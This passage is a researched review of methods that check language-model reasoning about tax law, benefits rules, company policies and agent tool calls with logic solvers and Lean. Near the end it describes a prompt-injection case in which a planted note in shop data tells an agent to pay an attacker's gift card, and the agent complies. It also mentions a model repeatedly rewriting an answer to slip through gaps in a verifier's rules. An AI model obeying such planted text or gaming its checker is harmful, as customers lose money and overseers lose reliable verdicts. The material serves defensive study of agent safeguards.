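| o3 | full translation | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5 | direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | full translation | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5 | facts only, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |
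| GPT-4.1 | facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1 | direct and facts only agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143 |

GPT-5 was less accurate with full translation than when it answered directly, but full translation cost less because many of its failures became referrals instead of wrong answers. The hand-written statutes helped GPT-5 most, raising its correct answers from 53 to 86.

The lowest average cost, $15.78 per case, comes from a single attempt by GPT-5, although Jurayj and colleagues attribute it in their discussion to two attempts that agree. The five referrals account for $13.50 of that average, so the nine wrong answers cost only about $228 in total. Requiring two attempts to agree removed three wrong answers, but the remaining six still cost about $228, and the number of referrals doubled. GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5, but its eight wrong answers cost about $23,400. Estimating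 costs is useful because a count of correct answers does not show this difference.

However, the formula assigns no cost to some large underestimates. If a system told Dora that she owed $317, which is exactly $5,000 too low, the error would cost nothing. If it told her $5,359, which is $42 too high, the error would cost $42. The formula also leaves out interest on unpaid tax. The "facts only" results had another advantage that might not exist with real taxpayers. The test cases recombine a limited stock of situations, so the five examples were probably often very close to the case being decided.

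### Results from 2026

Later models answer the same questions better without Prolog, but they may have improved partly because they had seen the questions before. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with and without the hand-written statutes. All twelve calculated amounts more accurately when they only translated the facts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10 to 82 percent, GPT-5.2's from 73 to 88 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 81 to 88. On the yes-or-no questions, all twelve did better when they answered directly.

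To test whether models had memorized SARA, Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked them to pick its original wording from a set of close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90 percent, GPT-5.2 at least 67 percent and GPT-4o about 25 percent. The researchers then changed the numbers in the statutes, in the cases or in both. When both changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy on yes-or-no questions that need a calculation fell from 96 to 70 percent when it answered directly, but only from 96 to 93 percent with Prolog.

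This is good evidence that the old scores were inflated, but weaker evidence that translation is robust, because the Prolog engine received the changed statutes already in logical form and the models did not have to process the new rules. Some of the fall in direct accuracy may also come from the new false statements, which missed the correct tax by only 1 to 5 percent and so required exact calculation.

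Prolog no longer reliably improves results when models also have to translate the statute. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 of the hardest SARA questions about amounts. The best result was 44.4 percent, from o3 with Prolog. Writing Prolog without examples raised GPT-5.1 from 16 to 44 percent, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 41 to 22 and the open model Qwen3-235B from 32 to 9. With so few questions, most of these figures are uncertain by 10 to 15 points either way. Many of the failed programs ran normally but returned the wrong amount, so referring only broken programs to an expert would not have caught them.

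Models can also improve on their direct answers without Prolog if they have better tools for reading the law. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file that models could search with ordinary text commands, and let them run Python for arithmetic. On the hard questions about amounts, this raised GPT-5.2 from 30 to 60 percent, higher than any Prolog score in *DeonticBench*, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36 to 54. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11. Runs that took more than ten minutes counted as wrong. But a reader can't check a Python calculation against the statute rule by rule, because the calculation doesn't state the law.

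The most recent test uses tax forms instead of statutes. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program with one function for each calculated cell. The models then rewrote the functions that gave wrong values on example returns, which list the correct value for every cell. The finished program is tested on a separate set of returns written by accountants.

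For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 filled in 38 percent of returns without any error when it worked directly, and 66 percent with web search. When it wrote a program instead, the program got 95 percent right at the first attempt and 100 percent after repair, so GPT-6 gained more from writing the program than from repairing it. Han and colleagues emphasize their cell-by-cell repair, but ordinary debugging also brought GPT-6 to 100 percent. With Claude Opus 5.5, ordinary debugging did better than their method, by 95 percent to 85. For 2024, their method did better with both models.

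The size of that gain is uncertain. The 2025 percentages are consistent with 50 test returns for models that worked directly and 40 for models that wrote programs, so the two groups apparently had different test sets. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a program is right, because the test returns ran only about 73 percent of its branches.

Han and colleagues therefore took 50 cells from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each one always gives the same result as a reference program. They succeeded for 43. Of the other seven, six failed because of mistakes by the model, and the last failed because of a mistake in the reference program, which gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions say $200,000. The proofs cover every possible input, so they are much stronger evidence for those 43 cells than the test returns are.

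Such automation could save a lot of work, since the US government's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. But forms are easier to translate than statutes, because officials have already decided what the statute means and written it out as instructions for ordinary taxpayers.

### The reasons for a benefits decision

A person who loses a benefit usually sees only the agency's letter, so checking the letter can be useful even when nobody outside the agency can inspect its software. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built such a check for CalFresh, California's food assistance program, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2026). They used the state's regulations and 50 published appeal decisions, ten for each of five topics: income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. From each decision they extracted the agency's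 explanation, its verdict and the facts of the case.

The language model o1 translated each regulation into a constraint with a citation, then translated the explanations into the same vocabulary. An SMT solver checked whether the constraints, the facts, the explanation and the verdict could all be true together. If they couldn't, it returned a small set of conflicting constraints, and the citations showed which regulations were involved.

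One applicant in San Diego County lived alone and had $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit, and the county stopped the benefits for that reason. The solver found no contradiction. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the verdict to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and cited the rule on gross income.

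They did the same with the other cases. The solver correctly classified all the original and reversed cases for four of the topics, and 90 percent of those for student status. It was less good at identifying which regulations were involved, with F1 scores from 51 for income to 83 for citizenship.

These results are weak evidence of how the check would perform on real letters, because every faulty case had a reversed verdict. The solver had to detect contradictions like "your income is too high, so you are eligible", which any reader would notice. Agencies are more likely to count the wrong income, apply last year's limit or overlook an exemption. The experiment didn't test such errors, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the check finds violations in explanations that look reasonable. The appeal decisions record how each appeal ended, so researchers could run a better test by checking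 whether the solver flags the letters that the agency failed to defend.

The check can also pass a letter that gives an irrelevant reason. If the county had stopped the benefits because the applicant owned a cat, that reason wouldn't contradict the income rule, so the letter would pass unless the constraints also limited the grounds for refusal. A letter that justifies a decision should give reasons that, together with the rules, entail it, and the solver can test for this too.

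### French benefits in Catala

Governments have long run their tax laws as programs, often in a form few people can read. France calculates its income tax with a system designed in 1990. Researchers who reverse-engineered it found 80,000 lines in a language the administration had invented for itself and 6,000 lines of C. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes this system and presents a programming language meant to stay close enough to the legal text that lawyers can check programs written in it.

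Programmers and lawyers write Catala code together, placing each piece next to the paragraph of law it implements. Catala's rules are defeasible, meaning that exceptions can override them. The main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling one's main home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples who file together, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who has used it in the past two years. A single person with a profit of $400,000 therefore pays tax on $150,000, while a couple who qualify for the higher limit pay no tax on the same profit. If two exceptions apply and contradict each other, the program stops with an error, as *CUTECat* (2024) explains. Lawyers can then see that the law itself may be inconsistent.

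Merigoux and colleagues also coded the French family benefits in Catala and compared the results with existing calculators. In their abstract they report a bug in the official implementation, but in their case study they write that the state's own simulator agreed with their program and that the discrepancy was in OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits. This research project shows that Catala can express a complicated benefits law, but not that an agency could maintain the program through years of amendments.

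### Terms without a fixed meaning

Many lawyers doubt that a program can state the law at all. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (Sileno, 2024) presents the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's version of this objection. Statutes use terms such as "reasonable" or "foreseeable", and nobody can list in advance everything these terms cover. Legislators sometimes choose vague terms to avoid committing themselves, and sometimes to cover situations no one has thought of yet.

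Even section 121 has such a term, since it applies only to a "principal residence". A person who divides the year between two houses may have a good argument for either. A program must return yes or no, so whoever writes the test for a principal residence is interpreting the law. Normally a legislature passes a law, an agency applies it, and a court can reject the agency's reading. Hildebrandt argues that coded law will "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke", because the programmer's reading takes effect in every case before any court has considered it.

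Exceptions raise a similar problem. Catala and other systems for defeasible rules can handle the exceptions that a statute lists. But a court may recognize an unwritten one, and the program will keep applying the general rule until someone changes the code. SARA avoids both difficulties by using statutes edited to remove ambiguity, so even a perfect score on it would not answer Hildebrandt's objection.

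Merigoux and colleagues reply that part of the law is still a calculation. They limit their claim to areas such as taxes, family benefits and pensions, where the law defines most of its terms and leaves little to judgment. The remaining vague terms can become inputs, as in SARA, which treats words that its statutes leave undefined as basic facts. For section 121, a person would decide which house is the principal residence, and the program would work out the tax.

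Writing the law as code can also expose interpretations that officials were already making without noticing, but only if the programming language forces someone to state them. Suppose a benefit starts one month after January 31. That could mean the last day of February or the first day of March, and the statute may not say which. Any software that calculates the date has to pick one. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala now lets programmers state the choice wherever the law or a ruling settles it, and an automated analysis checks whether the choice could affect a result. Catala originally relied on an off-the-shelf date library instead, and researchers had to look for the problem before they could fix it.

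Sileno accepts that nobody can be certain a formalization is correct. He concludes that people must be able to appeal a program's decisions, and that courts must be able to overrule the program and have their rulings built into it. A logic program is well suited to such corrections. If a court held that a decree like Dora's did not end a marriage for tax purposes, a programmer could change rule 1, and the agency could rerun its old cases to find everyone else whose tax would change. Vague terms that enter as inputs are harder to correct. A checkbox for "principal residence" records the official's answer but not the reasons, so the agency would also have to store the reasons for a court to review them.

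## Checking a language model's answers against a written policy

Many companies let chatbots answer questions about their policies, such as those on refunds and parental leave. A company whose chatbot wrongly promises a refund can lose money or be sued. Amazon Web Services sells a check for such answers through Bedrock, its platform for AI applications. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues call the system ARc, for Automated Reasoning checks. ARc translates the policy and the chatbot's answer into logic, and an SMT solver determines whether the answer follows from the policy.

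### Turning the policy into rules

A language model reads the policy one passage at a time. For each passage, it defines variables, each with a type and a short English description, and writes rules that connect them. A variable can be a yes-or-no fact, a number or a choice from a list. If a rule has a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again. A program then merges variables from different passages that have similar meanings. Otherwise, "fare" in one section and "ticket price" in another could become unrelated variables.

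People can review the rules before anyone uses them. ARc displays each rule in formal notation or as an English sentence built from a fixed template, so no language model can change the rule's meaning in the display. It also warns about unused variables and contradictory rules, and the solver can generate test cases for the reviewer to judge. A full review can still take a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

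### A refund question, from sentence to verdict

An and colleagues tried ARc on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Near its start, the policy tells passengers that they get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. Later sections list exceptions. ARc produced these two rules, among others:

- **Rule A:** if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
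- **Rule B:** if the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

In the solver's notation, rule B is `(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)`, where `=>` means "if … then" and comes before the two parts it connects.

A customer tells a chatbot that their flight operated but the airline denied them boarding, and asks whether they can get a refund. The chatbot says yes. ARc splits this exchange into premises P (the flight operated, the customer did not travel, the airline denied boarding) and a conclusion C (there is a refund). From P, rule A derives that there is no refund and rule B derives that there is one. P therefore contradicts the rules, and ARc returns the verdict "Impossible" along with the two conflicting rules.

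The chatbot's answer was correct here. The error was in the rules, because the first stage had not recognized a later section as an exception to rule A. A reviewer can fix rule A by adding "and the airline did not deny boarding". The solver then finds no counterexample, so the verdict changes to "Valid".

Suppose another customer says only that the flight operated and that they did not travel, and the chatbot again promises a refund. The solver finds one case where the promise is correct, because the airline denied the customer boarding, and one counterexample, where the customer overslept. The verdict is "Satisfiable", and the two cases show that the chatbot should have asked why the customer did not travel.

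With M for the rules, the four verdicts are:

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The rules exclude the customer's situation |
| Invalid | M and P ⊨ ¬C | The answer contradicts the rules |
| Valid | M and P ⊨ C | The answer follows from the rules |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows | The answer depends on facts that nobody mentioned |

ARc tests for "Impossible" first because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Without that test, the solver would have certified both "yes" and "no" as answers to the first customer before the repair.

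A solver helps most when several rules interact. In another example, a park charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth a dollar each. Credits cost 60 cents each and come in batches of five, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25 percent off. Visitors also pay a 10 percent tax on whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

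Without credits, the visit costs ($22.50 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75. With 15 credits, the fee is $28.125 + $10 = $38.125, but the visitor pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax. ARc found this counterexample to the chatbot's answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, accepted the answer because they assumed that the smaller discount made credits pointless. The system's builders chose this example, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

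### Three translations of each answer

A language model also translates the chatbot's answers, and it can misread them. ARc therefore has three models translate each answer independently and uses the solver to compare the results by meaning, so that differently written but equivalent formulas count as the same. The confidence in a claim "if P then C" is

(number of translations that entail the claim without ruling out P) / (number of translations).

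If two of three models translate a conclusion as "refund" and the third as "no refund", "refund" has a confidence of 2/3 and "no refund" has 1/3. By default ARc requires 3/3, so it would report that the translation is ambiguous and give a case where the translations differ. It has separate verdicts for text that it can't translate and text that is too complex.

Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. According to AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product only reports its findings, and the customer's software determines whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask a question.

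### What "99 percent soundness" means

An and colleagues report that ARc exceeds 99 percent soundness. They use the word for a measured rate, not for the logical guarantee:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

ARc was tested on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents with answers written by people. Wrong answers were created by removing conditions from correct ones, reversing them or merging contradictory ones. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. ARc judged each answer three times, using rules that nobody had reviewed.

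Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4 percent. But ARc approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It also failed to certify 85 percent of the valid answers. A system that approved nothing would have 100 percent soundness, and one that approved everything would still have 67 percent.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of valid answers that were certified. They chose this measure because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval.

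| Method | Answers approved | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 344 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 205 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, all three agree | 179 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 396 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
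| One judge with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,094 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |

LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, wrongly approved only one answer, but it failed to produce a usable formula in 696 of the 1,689 cases. The judges are language models that read the policy and the answer and give a verdict directly. SelfCheckGPT checks whether a model's repeated answers are consistent.

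Requiring three translations to agree raised soundness mostly by making ARc approve less. If ARc had used one translation and discarded approvals at random until 179 were left, its wrong approvals would have fallen from 27 to about 14, which already gives a soundness of 99.2 percent. Requiring agreement removed only about four more wrong approvals than random discarding would have.

The same calculation weakens the comparison with the judges. If the judge with extended thinking had kept a random 27 percent of its approvals, about 169 would have been right and 13 wrong, compared with 169 and 10 for ARc. That difference could easily be due to chance, especially since ARc's ten errors come from repeated runs and may involve as few as four questions. The benchmark doesn't show that ARc is more reliable than a judge that approves as few answers. ARc's clearer advantage is that it returns the rules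 behind each verdict, so a person can check them.

The share of ARc's approved answers that are correct also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If ARc's error rates stayed the same, 98.7 percent of the answers it approved would be correct for a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, but 89 percent for one that is right half the time.

AWS makes a less careful claim in its advertising, promising "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeating the figure the following June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the benchmark, ARc recognized 15 percent of correct answers, and 42 percent of its decisions were right overall. A customer could easily take the advertised figure to mean that ARc recognizes 99 percent of correct answers. AWS first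 made the claim three months before the paper appeared, so the figure may come from other tests.

### Reviewed rules, revised answers and outside tests

ARc does better when people have reviewed the rules. For the Ryanair policy, An and colleagues wrote 62 test questions and spent several hours correcting the rules. The number of valid answers that ARc certified rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. However, only about a third of the questions were new, because the reviewers had used the rest while correcting the rules. The test also included only 18 wrong answers, so ARc's true rate of wrong approvals could still be fairly high.

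A company can also send ARc's feedback to a language model and have it revise the answer. With reviewed policies from six businesses, the share of answers that ARc certified rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds. ARc itself determines which answers pass, so a model that keeps rewriting an answer might find a gap in the rules, though one result suggests that this is uncommon. ConditionalQA includes 14 questions that the documents do not answer. After up to ten revisions, ARc had certified an answer to one of them, compared with nine for the three judges together and all 14 for a single judge.

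No independent test of ARc seems to have been published. All but one of its authors work for AWS, although they declare no competing interests. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because the altered answers are not public. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) report that rules written with the same product improved a financial assistant's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. They also work for AWS, and their system only puts the rules in the model's prompt, so no solver checks its answers.

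### Correct reasoning from a wrong translation

The solver checks formulas, so its verdict applies to the policy only if the translation is right. ARc has three models translate each answer but formalizes the policy only once, so the three translations don't protect against errors in the rules. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is at least five hours late. An and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. If ARc formalized the rule as "a delay of at least five hours means a refund", it would certify a refund for someone who took the flight, with a confidence of 3/3.

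Independent translations can also contain the same mistake. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025), GPT-3.5 wrote a formula for each sentence and, separately, a concrete example to test it. In one case, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" both times, so the wrong formula passed its test.

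A wrong formula can also give the right verdict. If a rule says "more than five hours" instead of "at least five hours", tests with delays of four or six hours will still pass, and only a test with a delay of exactly five hours will fail. AWS's published output for the park may contain a similar mistake. The variable for the final fee is 38.125 in the case with credits, which leaves out the tax, and 35.75 in the case without credits, which includes it. The verdict is correct, but the variable apparently has two meanings. Tests that score only verdicts can therefore make translations look better than they are.

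The check ignores any detail that the policy has no variable for. In an example from AWS's documentation, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether the note is fake, the claim may count as valid.

### Measuring translation errors

When a policy is new, nobody has a correct formula to check a translation against, so researchers look for indirect signs of error. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and then translate that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, the two formulas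 were equivalent for only 44.7 to 66.2 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law.

The other translations weren't necessarily wrong, since the model may have translated the rule correctly and then made a mistake when translating back. Amrollahi and colleagues also warn that both formulas can agree and be wrong in the same way. The check is still somewhat informative. A separate language model compared the original rules with the English versions made from the formulas. It flagged shifts in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in rules that still failed the check after repairs as in rules that passed.

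In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) find ambiguity in the original text by comparing repeated translations of it into logic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, with settings that encourage variation. For 12 requirements, the solver found that the five formulas were not all equivalent. One of these requirements set a limit for air detection at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set another for "200 to 400 mL/min". The formulas differed at exactly 200. The solver's counterexample identified this value, and the model rewrote the requirement until all five translations matched.

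(They also report that only 44 percent of all pairs of formulas agreed at first. That can't be right if the other 52 requirements each had five matching formulas, because those requirements alone account for 81 percent of the pairs.)

Rewriting removes the disagreement, but the new wording may have a meaning that the engineers did not intend, so Hall and Eiers show it to a person. The method also misses any ambiguity that the model resolves the same way every time.

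Checking the rules for contradictions is a much weaker test. Hall and Eiers planted one fault at a time in the requirements, such as reversing what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. None of the 64 faults made the rules contradictory. Comparing the faulty formulas with the originals revealed 63 of the faults, but someone checking a new policy has no trusted original.

### Counterexamples and concrete tests

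Solvers can help models correct their mistakes by showing them a specific case. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. If the solver rejected an answer, the model could try up to five more times, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
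| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| The requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The counterexample made a large difference, but the solver checked the answers against the same formal rules that produced the feedback. This kind of repair only makes answers consistent with those rules. If a rule mistranslates a requirement in the policy, the model will learn to give the wrong answer and the rule will stay uncorrected.

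Raza and Milic-Frayling use concrete cases to test the formulas themselves. For example, a law school admission test includes the sentence "Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs". A model might wrongly translate this into a formula meaning that there is some type of machine they don't both repair. To test the formula, the model also describes a situation that the sentence allows, in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and one that it forbids, in which both repair televisions. The solver catches the error because the wrong formula allows the second situation too, since they might still not both repair radios.

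With GPT-4, between 21.7 and 75.2 percent of the problems passed all such tests, depending on the benchmark. After the researchers fixed some errors in the benchmarks' own answers, every answer that passed was correct. With the weaker GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed. One test of each kind per sentence can easily miss a boundary such as "exactly five hours", so a policy with many thresholds would need many more tests.

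### Checking the translation with a grammar

All these methods use a language model to check a language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) instead checks a model's translation of an English sentence into logic using a grammar that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar lists the sentence's possible meanings. For example, "every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. A fixed program turns each meaning into a formula, and a solver checks whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of these formulas. If the grammar can't analyze the sentence fully, the tool may give no verdict.

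On 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula containing a planted error, the tool classified every formula correctly. The best language-model judge caught only half of the errors, but all the judges were small open models, and a leading model might do much better. Clark and Katz also used the tool to filter translations for three standard reasoning benchmarks, so that the system answered a question only if every sentence in it passed. All its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 percent of the questions on the three benchmarks. On the first benchmark, using the first translation that ran gave correct answers to 76.5 percent of the questions, but about one answer in seven was wrong.

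These benchmarks consist of simple sentences, and the tool needs a profile for each benchmark that specifies how to express its terms in logic. A language model helped write the profiles. The tool does not generally recognize synonyms, and a real refund policy is likely to contain them.

A grammar also allows meanings that few readers would choose. The tool accepted "no A is P" as a translation of sentences like "some A is not P". In the same way, a policy stating that some tickets are not refundable could become a rule that no ticket is refundable, a reading that an airline's customers would not accept. Clark and Katz note that people rarely read such sentences this way, but suggest that the tool's accuracy would be 100 percent if these cases counted as genuine ambiguity.

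Another option is to formalize less. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for reports on damaged medical devices. Before a model writes the report, the system uses logic to check that the required information is present. It then checks that dates and identification numbers in the report exactly match the source. For ordinary sentences, it only measures how similar their meaning is to the source. The system caught over 83 percent of the invented details that it could compare exactly and 72 percent of the invented statements in free text.

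## Blocking actions that break the rules: agents that use software tools

An *agent* is a language model with access to software tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that cancels it. It acts by sending *tool calls*, each of which names a tool and gives its arguments. If a chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the company can still decline to pay, but an agent can pay the refund itself. A check on an agent therefore has to come before the tool runs, just as Pac-Man's supervisor checked each move before it was made. Tool calls are in one respect easier to check than a chatbot's answers, because they already have a fixed format and no language model has to translate them into logic first.

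Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker of this kind and tested it on customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Its policies are programs in Lean, the proof assistant. LeanGuard checks every call an agent proposes against the policy, and either passes it to the tool or refuses it.

### Permits, requirements and prohibitions

Policies for agents usually forbid all tool calls by default, and a *permit* then allows some class of them. For example, one permit in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets an agent process a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. AWS has sold a checker based on such rules since March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

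LeanGuard also has *requirements*, which must hold in addition to a permit, and *prohibitions*, which block a call even if a permit allows it. A call needs only one permit, so if an engineer wrote "the customer has confirmed" into one permit, a broader permit could let the same call through without a confirmation. If the condition is a requirement instead, it must hold for every call it covers.

Many rules concern what happened earlier. LeanGuard has three operators for them:

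- *Once*: a certain event happened at some point, for example the agent read the order's status before changing the order.
- *Previous*: something was true at the last relevant event.
- *Since*: a condition has held continuously from some event until now, for example the customer has stayed logged in since proving their identity.

Each operator can have a time limit and can be restricted to events that involve the same order, customer or conversation. AWS's product has similar rules. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and quantity within the past hour.

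With p for the permits that apply to a call, r for the requirements and f for the prohibitions, LeanGuard decides as follows:

allow ⇔ (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and no errors

The last condition covers missing information. Suppose a prohibition blocks refunds to accounts with a fraud warning, and the fraud database is down. Under the closed world assumption, any account would count as having no warning, so the refund would go through. LeanGuard instead treats the missing record as an error and refuses the call.

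### An exchange, checked twice

In the main example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer wants to exchange an item for one with a different price. The data the agent reads contains a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved the exchange. The note also instructs the agent to settle the price difference with a gift card that belongs to an attacker. The agent treats the note as true and proposes the exchange.

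LeanGuard takes its facts from the shop's database and from its own log of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the note has no effect on the check:

| Rule | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Permit: the agent may use the exchange tool | holds | holds |
| The customer is logged in and owns the order | holds | holds |
| The agent has read the order's status | holds | holds |
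| The order has been delivered | holds | holds |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | **fails** | holds |
| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | **fails** | holds |
| The order has not been exchanged before | holds | holds |

LeanGuard blocks the first call and returns the rules that failed, with a hint to ask the customer for confirmation. The customer confirms on a separate screen, and the agent sends a second call with a payment method from the customer's account. The second call satisfies every rule. The confirmation is valid only once and only for these arguments, so the agent can't reuse it for a different exchange.

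LeanGuard logs the exchange before the tool runs, so if the agent gets no reply and tries again, the last rule in the table fails and the customer doesn't get two exchanges. This order is easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example in Dogwood, the language that AWS released in August for rules about past events. A policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, so it blocks the third, which brings the total to $6,000.

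### What the theorem covers

Sankar and colleagues prove that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's formula in temporal logic. They define the meaning of the formulas separately from the program that evaluates them, using an existing Lean library for temporal logic. That library's operators describe the future, so they reverse the history, putting the newest event first. This turns "once" into "eventually", "previous" into "next" and "since" into "until". Lean checks the proofs when engineers build the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't have to prove anything during a conversation.

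The theorem rules out bugs in the checker, such as a miscalculated time limit. To conclude that an agent can't do anything the company forbids, we must also assume that the facts are true, that every call that matters passes through the checker, and that the policy matches what the company meant.

Consent is the least reliable of the facts. The theorem covers whether a record of the customer's confirmation exists and is unused, but not whether the customer agreed. In the experiments, a language model acted as the confirmation screen and sometimes got the record wrong. One approval left out a limit that the customer had set on the payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a paper on another checker, describes a similar approach to planted notes, in which nothing in a tool's output can establish consent and the user must have authorized the specific target of an action.

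The history can also be incomplete. AWS's product keeps a separate history for each session, and the calling software chooses the session ID. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so a limit of three refunds per session does little to limit total refunds if the software can keep opening sessions.

On the second assumption, the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the position of a check determines what it can detect and block. A checker that monitors the refund tool can't stop an agent that changes the database through a general command line. LeanGuard blocks such general commands because it can't determine in advance what they will do. This is safe, but it makes LeanGuard poorly suited to agents that write and run software, since they need these commands for ordinary work.

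### Drafting the policy

A language model drafted LeanGuard's customer-service policies from the benchmark's written ones, and people then reviewed and corrected the drafts. The result has 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how much correction such drafts need. Their system's automatic checks showed that 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline, and 7 of 53 for a shop, could not work as written. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two login tools, so no user could ever log in.

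A program can find such faults by comparing the rules with the list of tools. Other faults appear only in use, so Yu and colleagues also test the rules on recorded conversations of unguarded agents. During development, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9 percent of the calls to one tool in tasks that the agent had completed correctly.

These checks mostly find rules that block too much. A rule that allows too much may cause no trouble in recorded conversations, because nobody tried to exploit it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a product that turns plain English into rules and uses automated reasoning to flag those that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. But no such tool can detect that the $500 in John's permit should have been $50.

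### The customer-service benchmark

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent has tools, a database and a written policy. They used 278 tasks and five Qwen models, ranging from very small to 27 billion parameters. Each model did every task three times: without LeanGuard, with LeanGuard returning only a notice that it had refused a call, and with LeanGuard also returning the rules the call broke and a hint.

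| | Unguarded | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
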